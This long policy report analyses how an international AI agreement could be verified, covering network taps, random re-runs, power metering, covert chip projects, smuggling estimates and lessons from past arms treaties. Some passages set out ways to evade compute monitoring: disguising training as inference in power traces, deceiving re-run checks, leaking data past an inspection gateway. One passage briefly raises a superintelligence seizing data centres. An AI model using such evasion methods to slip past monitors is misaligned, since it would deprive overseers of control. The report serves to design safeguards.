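3. The foreign inspector receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data.
4. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes and asks for the data behind them. The operator has to deliver that data to a secure facility for checking, and can't substitute a doctored version because the hash would no longer match.

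An operator might smuggle information out inside legitimate traffic, for instance in the timing of messages or in technical fields that nobody reads. The gateway therefore resends each message on its own schedule and overwrites those fields with random numbers. Both sides contribute to these numbers, and each must commit to its contribution before seeing the other's, so that neither can choose the numbers to hide a message.

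Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, which matters because nobody has found a reliable way to prove to a hostile government that a complex chip contains no hidden functions. A simple glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that only correct hashes leave the building.

The gateway would make it hard for an operator who secretly trained a model inside the building to get the model out, or to use it from outside, without leaving a record. It would not prevent the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but so far they have only a design.

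Taps between the servers inside a data centre would reveal more about the work, but the traffic there is far heavier. Baker and colleagues say that tapping all of it would mean redesigning the proprietary hardware that connects the chips. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that it is still unresolved whether split optical signals would need amplifying and whether factories could make enough taps in time. Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration in a data centre that only does inference.

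Another advantage of taps is that inspectors can re-examine old records years later with newer software, so cheating that goes undetected in 2027 could still be discovered in 2030.

### Re-running a random sample

Inspectors can check a data centre's records by re-running a random sample of its work on chips they trust. Even with complete records, they could not repeat all the work without building a second data centre. If the operator says that a model gave a certain answer, inspectors give the same model the same question and compare the answers. For training, they load a saved copy of the partly trained model, train it on the next batch of logged data, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy.

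Suppose that a share *f* of the logged work units is false and inspectors check *n* units at random. The chance that one check misses is 1 − *f*, so the chance that at least one of them finds a false unit is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the units are false and inspectors check 300, the probability that they find at least one false unit is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only 0.1% are false, they need to check about 3,000 units to reach the same probability.

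These numbers are small enough to be useful. At the chip speed used earlier for Grok 4, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in a month, so an illegal run of that size would take up about 1% of the data centre's work that month. If each work unit is one chip-hour, a single trusted chip could do 300 checks in less than two weeks, although a large model would need several chips to hold it.

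Inspectors could also draw one sample from computing work worldwide. With 15 million H100-equivalents, the same run would be about 0.0064% of a month's work, and a 95% chance of catching it would require about 47,000 checks. Those checks would need only about 65 trusted chips, or 650 if re-running work on unfamiliar hardware took ten times as much computation.

The formula depends on several assumptions, and a cheat would try to break each of them.

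The log must be complete, because inspectors sample only from logged units and a training run that the operator left out can never be sampled. The operator must also commit to its records before it learns which units the inspectors will choose, so the hashes go to the inspectors immediately.

Checking a false unit exposes cheating only if the check detects that the unit is false. If 1% of units are false and each passes its check half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding the cheating, instead of 95%. Baker and colleagues list detecting data and code designed to deceive a re-run as an unsolved research problem.

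The checks must also pass honest work. Computers round numbers, and AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so two honest runs can give slightly different answers. If one honest unit in 1,000 fails its check, 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A worldwide monthly sample of 47,000 would produce about 47 false alarms, each of which might look like evidence of cheating. Operators can avoid much of this problem by making their calculations exactly repeatable. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reports that doing so reduces performance by about 5%.

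### Looking for work that nobody logged

Power meters help detect missing log entries. Each chip has a limited number of hours in a month and uses electricity when it works. An analyst can estimate how much time and power the reported jobs should have taken. If the data centre used much more power, or if the jobs seem strangely slow, some work is missing from the log.

Power measurements catch large omissions from an operator's reports but miss small ones. In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification technology, says it aims to estimate an H100's computing from its power use to within 10%. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 10% error could hide the work of 10,000 chips, enough to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. The same measurements would easily reveal that an operator had secretly used half of the year's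 compute on a successor to Grok 4.

Electricity meters are better for measuring how much work chips did than for identifying what kind of work it was. Some researchers have hoped to recognise training by its pattern of power use. The reviewer of Plan A tested this by asking an AI system to train a model so that a graph of the chip's power use formed the outline of a reclining man. The system did a decent job, and the training was genuine. A cheat could presumably imitate the pattern of inference too. The total amount of electricity used is harder to hide.

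### Keeping a data centre to inference

The reviewer, who claims no expertise and took several hardware figures from ChatGPT, asked whether the safeguards proposed for Plan A's inference data centres would make training there a thousand times slower without slowing inference much. The thousandfold target comes from an optimistic estimate that about 0.1% of the world's compute would stay outside the monitoring system. At a thousandth of its normal training speed, the other 99.9% would be about as useful for training as the unmonitored 0.1%, so slowing it further would achieve little.

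The simplest safeguard is to keep the connections between groups of chips slow, which would also help to enforce a training ban. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The reviewer thinks ten megabytes a second per rack of chips is enough for serving text. At that speed, a rack would take more than a day to send one full set of the updates that racks exchange while training a trillion-parameter model. An ordinary training run needs a new set every few seconds or minutes.

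Developers have found ways to train with much less communication by having each group work alone for a while and then send a compressed summary. The reviewer roughly estimates that such methods might reduce the slowdown to a factor of ten. That estimate is based on a model with 72 billion parameters, trained by 20 groups. A leading data centre would have to coordinate thousands of groups, and how well the methods work at that scale is an open question.

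Tighter limits would help. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an assessment of five such methods, judges it practical to remove the fast cables between racks and limit the remaining links to as little as 100 kilobits a second. At that speed, the same set of updates would take two and a half years. But the reviewer thinks a rack needs a few megabytes a second to serve text, so customers would also notice if the limit applied to a whole rack.

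Video is a harder case because it needs far more bandwidth than text. A link fast enough for an AI system that makes films or watches a computer screen might also be fast enough for training. One of Plan A's authors agreed that this problem is unsolved. He or she added that inspectors should worry about traffic in both directions, because a small hidden cluster could do the training using data produced by the declared chips.

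Another safeguard is to erase each rack's memory regularly and reload only approved models, so that a partly trained model can't build up over time. In a first test by Amodo Design, a hardware company that is developing equipment for Plan A, the wipe took about 24 hours and, by the reviewer's reading, left more than 100 terabytes unerased. Another participant in the discussion estimated that a current large model and its training data structures take up 10 to 20 terabytes, so at least five such models could survive the wipe. Plan A's author answered that moving the storage drives out of the racks might shorten the process to 43 minutes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that memory wipes may still be impractical, because they would have to erase more than 99.99% of a rack's memory and the hardware may have memory that outsiders can't see.

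The reviewer also asked how inspectors who re-run a program would know whether it was training or inference, since a cheat could disguise the code. The author replied that they would not need to know, because operators would be allowed to run only programs and models from an approved list, and inspectors would only check that the program they re-ran was on it. This is a good answer for a data centre that serves finished models, but it doesn't work on Plan A's research campuses, where people write new programs every day and inspectors would have to understand what each one does.

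### How to inspect without taking secrets

An inspector who re-runs a rival's computations needs the rival's model, code and sometimes its customers' private prompts. Few governments would hand these to a foreign power, and companies would object as well.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides share control of a small cluster. The inspecting country supplies and operates the machines, so it can trust their results. The country under inspection guards the building and controls everything that leaves it, which would ideally be only a pass-or-fail result. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* similarly separates the simple taps that record everything from the complicated software that checks the recordings. That software would run in a facility with no outside connection and receive only a random sample of them.

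The inspector's machines might still send out information secretly, for example through radio emissions. Researchers have estimated that physical isolation could limit such leaks to kilobits a second, for less than 1% of a data centre's cost. At one kilobit a second, stealing a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years, but stealing a two-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 16 seconds. Isolation therefore protects the models much better than the ideas behind them. Leaked ideas would matter less under Plan A's default policy, which publishes most algorithms anyway, than under its more secretive alternatives.

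Another proposal would leave the re-running to machines the operator controls. Without seeing the model or the code, inspectors would confirm only that the day's work divides into many small, separate jobs, each with limited input, output and computation. Answering a question fits within these limits. According to one of the researchers behind the idea, a large training run would exceed them by a factor of a million or more. The reviewer found the proposal promising but had not yet determined whether it would work.

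Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually offer a better method. They let an operator show that a particular program produced a particular result without revealing the program's secrets. Inspectors would need proofs for only a sample of the results. Researchers usually dismiss such proofs as too computationally demanding for AI, and in the reviewer's own experiments on tiny models, each proof took over a million times as long as the original calculation. Even at that rate, if inspectors asked for a proof of one word fragment in every billion, the proofs would use about 0.1% of the data centre's compute.

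This argument has weakened since the reviewer published it. Plan A's author had heard from specialists that the proofs might need another ten thousand times more computation, which the reviewer disputed. The reviewer then found that a cheat could secretly send tens of terabytes before being caught, instead of the few gigabytes originally estimated. The reviewer still considered this acceptable, but it is enough to send a trillion-parameter model many times over. The proof software could also have faults, and past systems have had errors that let people prove false statements.

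Governments also have to choose who inspects. An international agency has less reason than a rival to steal secrets, but it takes longer to set up and has no spies. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. They also suggest that AI systems might one day replace human auditors, because their memory can be erased after the inspection.

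### People, and how the layers support one another

Interviews and whistleblower schemes need no new equipment, so governments could begin them almost immediately. For whistleblowing to work, employees have to know what their employer has told the inspectors. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees read some of these declarations in confidence. An employee who knew that half the chips were training a new model could then spot a declaration that contradicted this. They also propose that employees meet inspectors regularly in person, so that a government could not easily silence them.

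Large projects are vulnerable to whistleblowing. OpenAI named 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94%. For a team of 20, it would be about 18%. Even that may be too high, because a state would probably choose those 20 for their loyalty and watch them closely. Violations could require smaller teams as AI systems take over more of the programming.

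The layers are most useful together. Suppose an operator wants to hide a training run in a declared data centre. If it leaves the run out of the log, the power meters may show too much electricity for the reported work. If it invents customer requests to explain the electricity, inspectors may sample some of them and fail to reproduce the answers. It could try to alter the hashes to make the log appear consistent, but it would need to break into the gateway without the inspectors noticing. If the chips also keep signed records, the operator would have to exploit a flaw in their security features as well.

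Someone has to carry out each of these steps, whether finding the flaw in the chip, opening the equipment or writing the false log, and any of these people might tell an inspector or a foreign intelligence service. The technical layers therefore increase the number of people who have to keep the secret, and the human layers make the technical ones riskier to attack.

If three layers each had a 60% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, together they would catch it about 94% of the time. In practice some failures would be related, because a government that controls a data centre's staff, guards and equipment suppliers could weaken several layers at once. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but nobody has tested that claim against a determined state.

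### What is ready

Inspectors could already count chips, install cameras, remove cables and question staff. Most other verification methods are unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. In early 2025, they found that hardly anyone was working on most of the specific problems.

Work has since begun on several of them, but testing lags behind. Lucid Computing cites a status report by Amodo Design, which found significant progress on the algorithms for re-running work. The report rated three areas as not on track: the security of the re-run machines, the reliable installation of taps, and the physical audits. No one had begun organised tests that try to defeat the re-run method.

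Lucid plans to run such tests over 18 months at a government-funded research institute in Europe, using 16 H100s that do real work. The institute's experts will choose the attacks without showing them to Lucid in advance, and the results will be published even if the system fails. Lucid has an interest in the technology's success, so the testers' independence matters. The company says that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody knows how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

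If governments needed an agreement before the equipment was ready, they could make up for some of the gaps by giving inspectors greater access. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could live near the data centres, enter at any hour and read code on the operator's own screens. Operators would lose some secrecy, because the methods that protect their models and algorithms are among the least developed. Rivals would therefore have to reveal more to each other under an agreement made in a hurry than under one made after several years of preparation.

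### Which rules could inspectors check?

The prospects differ a good deal from one kind of rule to another.

| Rule | What inspectors need to know | Most useful methods | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large training runs | Whether many chips trained one model together | Slow links, network taps, staff interviews | Best in the near term, but low-communication training weakens the links |
| A cap on total compute | How much work every declared chip did | Power meters, chip records | Meters could expose a large excess; a small one needs reliable chip records |
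| Approved models or methods only | Which programs and models ran | Taps with random re-runs, chip records | Plausible for finished models, much harder for research |
| Safe conduct | What the models did and whether it was dangerous | Safety tests on a shared cluster, whistleblowers | Inspectors could confirm that a test took place, but might still dispute what the result means |

Another advantage of a ban on large runs is that it can still work if one verification method fails. If slow links make a cheat's training run take ten times as long, inspectors have ten times as long to find it. A rule about approved methods gives them less time, because a researcher could test a forbidden method in an afternoon on a few chips.

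The size of a forbidden activity affects how easily it can be detected as much as its type does. MIRI's limit on post-training is 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit on ordinary training. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a violation of that size would use only about 0.1% of a month's computing. Inspectors would need 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of catching it, and almost no chance of detecting it from power-meter readings.

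None of these methods makes it easy to control what people do with an approved model. A data centre could log everything and pass every re-run while its customers used the model to design a more powerful successor. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists limits on permitted uses among the rules its records could support, but somebody would still have to read the questions and answers and judge which counted as forbidden research.

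## Could a hidden project escape detection and catch up?

Monitoring declared chips does not protect against chips that a government never declared. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for monitoring known data centres, excludes undeclared ones. It calls them "a very important, upstream problem" and says the solutions are likely to be more political than technical.

Whether a covert project succeeds depends on how many chips a state can hide and how many the project needs. It needs more under an agreement that lets everyone else keep advancing, because the cheating state then has further to go to catch up.

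### How investigators would look for undeclared chips

Investigators would begin at the factories of TSMC and the memory makers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Investigators could therefore estimate how many chips exist by comparing chip production with memory sales, then use sales records to find the owners.

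Researchers without legal powers have already done part of this work. The Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten use cover 20.2 million chips and identify the owners of 15.7 million, about 78%. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They use that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

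Finding the chips is harder than naming their owners. Epoch AI has located data centres holding only about 15% of the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of public data, estimated that it covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers. Governments could demand records that these researchers never saw, and Plan A estimates that governments could trace 98.5% or more of existing chips. That estimate is plausible for chips that companies bought openly, but it is far above what researchers have achieved so far.

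Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the visible signs disappear as sites get smaller (see table).

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Cooling equipment | How easily it blends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
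| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units | Fits in a 12-metre container and looks like millions of other commercial sites |

One researcher's image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10,000-chip figure is based on this analysis alone, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Their table applies to owners who are not trying to hide their sites. They think that if a state actively conceals its site, nobody could rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

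Electricity records help in the same range. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which is hard to overlook on a public grid, though a state could generate its own power. They also estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year. A 10 MW site could hold about 7,700 H100s, or the equivalent of about 31,000 if it used chips three years newer. So even if satellites stay equally good at finding buildings, they will miss more compute every year.

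Human sources and inspections depend less on the size of the building. Baker and colleagues suggest asking the companies that supply data centres what they have sold and to whom. Inspectors could also compare finished buildings with their plans, as the IAEA does, to check that a declared data centre has no hidden rooms full of undeclared chips. Informants could reveal a site that looks ordinary from the air. But the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can hide the real size of a very large project for years.

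Koopmanschap and Barten argue that investigators need to do this search only once, as long as officials track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. They assume that each government applies the controls honestly, and they don't address how the United States and China would check each other. Since China has its own chip factories, American auditors would need continuous access to them.

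### What smuggling shows

The best evidence that chips can disappear comes from breaches of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents reported in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The median estimates, about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, are fairly close, but both depend on guesses. For example, Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of smuggling is detected, partly because that is the detection rate for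 tax evasion.

Officials may have underestimated chip smuggling to China. People familiar with US investigations doubted that any organised network could supply the country with more than 100,000 restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Epoch AI later estimated that all networks together had supplied about 466,000. The largest scheme on its list, which US prosecutors allege involved employees of the server maker Supermicro, accounts for about 80,000. It could still be true that no single network can supply more than 100,000 chips, but a government could buy from several.

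Small purchases are also hard to notice. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Fifty-six chips would not help a covert project much, but they are more than three times the number that MIRI's draft treaty allows at an unmonitored site.

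Smuggling differs from a covert project because Chinese buyers were evading American law and had no reason to hide the chips from Beijing. Under an agreement, China would have to find and declare the smuggled chips, and the United States would have trouble checking the declaration because the sellers' records often show the chips in another country. If smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents, China could declare 560,000 and hide 100,000, and the declared total would still be well within Epoch AI's range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* found that estimates of China's total stock varied widely, and argued that the US government needs better information from cloud companies about their customers.

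Counting chips on site can narrow the uncertainty. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. The gap does not show where the other 50,000 went or whether anyone smuggled them, but it gives investigators a specific company to question. A chip register would routinely provide such leads.

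### Plan A's estimates of 0.5% and 20%

Plan A's supplement on covert projects combines a model of secret sites with a model of AI progress. It estimates how much compute China could divert through a competent effort begun one year before the deal, assuming that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently but gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. One co-author puts the median at roughly 0.5% and thinks a secret American project could divert a similar share, though the team studied that case less closely.

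All of these are judgements, and the team says its members had different intuitions. American intelligence might strongly suspect a project of this size long before it had "unambiguous evidence", and somebody would then have to decide whether suspicion was enough. The estimate covers only the diversion of the chips, and the project would still have to avoid discovery while it operated, perhaps for years.

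The same co-author puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal at about 20%, including cases in which the project comes close enough to force the other governments to react. A passage from the plan, quoted by a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, puts the chance that a covert project stays undetected and advances fast enough to win at less than 10%. The figures are compatible because the lower one covers only outright victory in one particular scenario, while the co-author's includes more kinds of failure.

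The plan concluded from the lower figure that a covert project would not be worth attempting. The reader disagreed, because China would benefit from slowing the United States down even if its own secret project failed. The deterrence formula partly supports this objection. The penalty *L* applies only if the cheat is caught, so a secret project that fails without being discovered costs little more than its chips and staff. A low chance of success therefore deters a government much less than a high chance of discovery does.

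### What 100,000 hidden chips could do

Epoch AI says that 660,000 H100-equivalents are roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. If we round that to 20 million, 0.5% is 100,000 H100-equivalents. As calculated earlier, that many chips would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in about 7 hours and finish a run on Grok 4's scale in about 145 days. The 20,000 chips at the bottom of Plan A's range would take about 35 hours to reach the limit and two years to finish the run, while the 280,000 at the top would take two and a half hours and 52 days.

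A higher legal limit gives investigators more time. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals that would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The same 100,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. But a higher limit also lets everyone train more powerful models legally, so it helps only if those models are safe.

These times cover a single training run that works on the first attempt. A secret team would also need chips for experiments and failed runs. A copy of Grok 4, a model from 2025, would not put a state ahead. To get a decisive lead, the team would have to go well beyond the best existing models, and nobody knows how much compute that would take.

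A hidden project is also more likely to be discovered the longer it runs. If other states had a 20% chance each year of finding the site, they would have only about an 8% chance during a 145-day run, but a 67% chance over five years. The project would have to last about 21 months before the chance of discovery reached the 32% that deters cheating in Gan's example. An agreement therefore becomes much safer if it can slow a covert project, even if it can't make the site easier to see.

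### The necessary number of chips keeps falling

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute a covert project needs, but estimates of the pace differ. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year, while MSADS, the pooled-compute proposal, assumes a tenfold improvement.

In the discussion of AI Futures Project's launch post, one of Plan A's authors imagined a covert project that improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 over a decade in which the rest of the world had dismantled its AI chips. That is equivalent to a factor of 1.26 to 1.58 a year, a much lower rate. The table shows what each rate would mean.

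| Improvement per year | Chips that match 16 of today's after two years | Chips that match 100,000 of today's after two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 times | 10 | 63,000 | 32,000 |
| 1.58 times | 6 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 times | 2 | 11,000 | 400 |
| 10 times | Less than 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

If the number of chips a project needs falls by a factor of three each year, one that needs 100,000 today would need about 11,000 in two years, which is close to the size at which satellites can no longer reliably detect it. The same drop would take less than a year at a factor of ten and about a decade at a factor of 1.26.

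The lowest rates apply to a small, isolated team, and the higher ones to a worldwide industry that tests its ideas on enormous numbers of chips. One participant in the same discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, a secret team with few chips would find it hard to sustain even a threefold rate, and an agreement that slows open research would slow it further. The high rates are more relevant when the lawful industry keeps publishing new methods that the secret team can copy.

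Extending the table much further would be a mistake. The projection that one chip could do the work of 100,000 after five years assumes no physical limit prevents it, and a single chip might not have enough memory to hold the model. But the agreement is at risk before one chip is enough, as soon as the necessary cluster can fit in an ordinary-looking building.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". As dangerous training requires fewer chips, they expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, while factory tracking and the monitoring of declared chips keep working at greater cost. Their analysis excludes ordinary graphics chips. If these became useful for dangerous training, investigators would have far more hardware to track.

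### Training across many small sites

A state could spread its hidden chips across many sites by using the low-communication training methods described earlier. If it used a hundred sites with 1,000 H100s each, every site would be too small for satellites to pick out reliably. A training run on Grok 4's scale would take about 290 days if the slow connections between sites doubled the training time. If they made it ten times as long, the run would take four years, and the project might be obsolete before it finished.

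Spreading a hidden project across many sites also gives investigators more chances to find it. If each of a hundred sites had an independent 3% chance of discovery in a year, investigators would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Each site needs builders, electricians and guards, and investigators who captured one site could learn about the others. These risks would be smaller if a single security service ran all the sites and kept its staff from learning about one another.

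Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programmes and checks on each chip's chain of custody could still work against small sites, where satellite images and inspections are much less useful. An agreement should therefore give priority to tracking chips and protecting informants, because better satellites would mainly help to find large, conspicuous sites, which a careful cheat would avoid.

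### What the hidden project has to overtake

Under a halt, the best lawful models stop improving, so a hidden project that is behind has a fixed target, and one that is already ahead can extend its lead from the first day. It could start with a published model and train it further. MIRI's draft limits such training to 10²³ FLOP, which 100,000 chips would exceed in 42 minutes. The draft also restricts research and publication, which reduces the outside help available to a hidden project. Over a long halt, however, even a slow project can get ahead of developers that comply.

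Under Plan A, a covert project would have to catch up with lawful projects whose compute keeps growing. In one version of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, while the world has 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. The lawful projects therefore have about 200 times as much compute for research, and the covert project would need much better algorithms to compensate. If its algorithms improved threefold each year, its effective compute would grow 27-fold in three years, but lawful compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and the start of 2033. This is the main support for Kokotajlo's claim, as summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace.

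The comparison understates the covert project's strength for two reasons. First, Plan A publishes most new methods, and it estimates that covert projects could use about 38% of all progress. Second, the lawful projects deliberately hold back, and once they pause in the mid-2030s, the covert project again has a fixed level of capability to reach. Plan A expects reliable lie detectors and better monitoring technology to have ruled out a hidden project by 2040, but governments can't count on those inventions when they sign.

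A pooled project has the same compute advantage while it keeps advancing, but loses it when it pauses. It can also keep its methods more secret than Plan A would. Its particular weakness is that people from the cheating state may work inside it, and they could take home an idea or help steal a finished model. Since 16 H100s have enough memory for a trillion-parameter model, a hidden site with 100,000 H100s could run about 6,000 copies. The cheating state could then skip the training run and use the copies for AI research.

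A covert project would be furthest behind under inspected development, because lawful companies would keep building at close to full speed. A state would gain little by secretly repeating what it could do openly. It would have a stronger reason to hide work that inspectors had stopped as too dangerous, and might need only modest resources to continue it, since it could start from its own newest lawful model. Deterrence by sabotage provides no list of declared chips, so intelligence services would have to assess every known data centre in the rival country and search for others.

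### Would it be safer to dismantle the chips?

Some critics of Plan A would rather destroy AI compute than monitor it. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's launch post, one proposed that the United States, its allies and China destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. The critic estimated that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would then take 10 to 20 years, and trusted governments more to control large physical objects than to control algorithms.

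The critic was not very worried about covert projects. A government frightened enough to destroy its own chip industry might be too frightened to cheat, and would expect an attack if others caught it. The critic thought spies would have a more than 70% chance of uncovering a project. Even a secret superintelligence would need factories and robots to turn its abilities into military power, and in a world with little advanced industry, other states would probably see them being built. Under Plan A, by contrast, the superintelligence could try to seize existing data centres and robots.

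One of Plan A's authors thought the proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, but pointed out that 100,000 hidden chips would be a much bigger advantage once everyone else had destroyed theirs. The hidden team might spend a decade improving its algorithms while negotiations over restarting AI development dragged on, until it was only a few years from automating AI research. Another participant doubted that fear of AI would prevent cheating, because governments that consider AI very dangerous would agree on a stricter limit, but each could still gain by slightly exceeding it.

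The critic believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use. In that time, 100,000 H100s running continuously could do about 6.3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for roughly twelve training runs the size of Grok 4's. A covert project with no source of new chips would then be badly short of working ones, although it could make them last longer by using them less. Under Plan A, the world keeps making chips, so the risk of diversion continues. If the stock grew to 20 billion and one in a thousand new chips went missing, a cheat could have about 20 million.

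Dismantling is therefore probably safer in the long run, if governments keep the factories closed, but more dangerous at first. For the first five years, hidden chips would still work, and a secret project would have almost no lawful competition. Governments that chose this route would need to search thoroughly for existing chips before destroying their own, because any large stock they missed could leave one state with most of the world's working AI compute.

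## Would violations be punished, and what follows if a party leaves?

After a hidden data centre is discovered, the project inside it can continue until some government decides that the evidence is good enough and acts on it. Earlier arms treaties show where this process tends to go wrong.

### Bans that a member broke or left

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and kept making germ weapons. In April 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory and asked for an explanation. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Under the convention, the United States could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Nobody had the right to visit the city. President Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that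 the military was responsible. By then, defectors had revealed a programme about ten times as large as Western intelligence had estimated.

Detection failed because the Americans had a strong clue within a year but no way to turn it into proof. An AI agreement without a right to enter suspected sites would have the same weakness. A covert AI project is easier to trace in one respect, since its chips have to come from a factory, whereas anthrax can be grown from a tiny sample. But a training run is unlikely to cause an accident that outsiders notice.

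Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb. Russia, Syria's protector, helped negotiate the deal, and Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Three days later, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase. International investigators blamed the Syrian government for the attack that October, and within weeks Russia used its veto to end their mandate. Syrian forces still used chlorine in the town of Douma a year after the American strike.

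Here the violation was detected, but states failed to agree on a collective response. The American response was fast but too limited to deter the next attack. In an AI agreement, the United States or China might shield a middle power from punishment, as Russia shielded Syria. The comparison is imperfect, because Syria's weapons did not threaten Russia, whereas an AI system that escaped human control in a client state could also harm that state's protector.

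North Korea's case involved both a breach and an exit. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that the country's plutonium did not match its records. The agency asked to inspect two more sites, partly based on intelligence from member states. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave the three months' notice that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires for withdrawal. It suspended the withdrawal one day before the notice ran out. In January 2003 it announced that it was resuming the withdrawal and claimed that only one day of notice remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed broad sanctions five days later.

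Inspectors had detected the problem more than a decade before North Korea's nuclear test, and other governments had almost four years between its withdrawal and the test. In Gan's scenario, a cheating follower needs less than nine months after a year of pause. Even before it had a bomb, North Korea could threaten Seoul with artillery, which made attacking its reactors very risky. A small state that couldn't make such a threat would be easier to stop.

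### Where inspections worked

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692. For thirteen years, each country's inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the other country and checked what left it. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, required each side to phase out more than four thousand warheads, according to Scher and colleagues, and to share data from its missile tests.

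Under both treaties, each government checked the other and took complaints to a joint commission, which could discuss them but had no power to judge them. If the other side cheated, a government could leave and rebuild its own forces. This was enough partly because a few dozen extra missiles would not have let either side disarm the other, so both could safely spend months arguing about a suspicious reading.

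The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. Relations had worsened since 2001, so the end of inspections may not explain the breach. The United States did not leave the treaty until 2019, and its withdrawal freed Russia to build the missiles openly. Ikle had doubted in 1960 that a penalty of this kind would deter anyone.

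Factory-gate inspections could work for AI chips much as they did for missiles. The mild enforcement that accompanied missile inspections is harder to apply to AI, because a state that cheats on an AI agreement might gain a decisive advantage within months.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation sceptical of such deals, rejects the whole comparison. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapon that inspectors can count and cap, and that states compete over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and skilled people. This is a strong objection to limits on AI capabilities, but a weaker one to limits on chips, since two of those three inputs are physical and most of the proposals here would count them.

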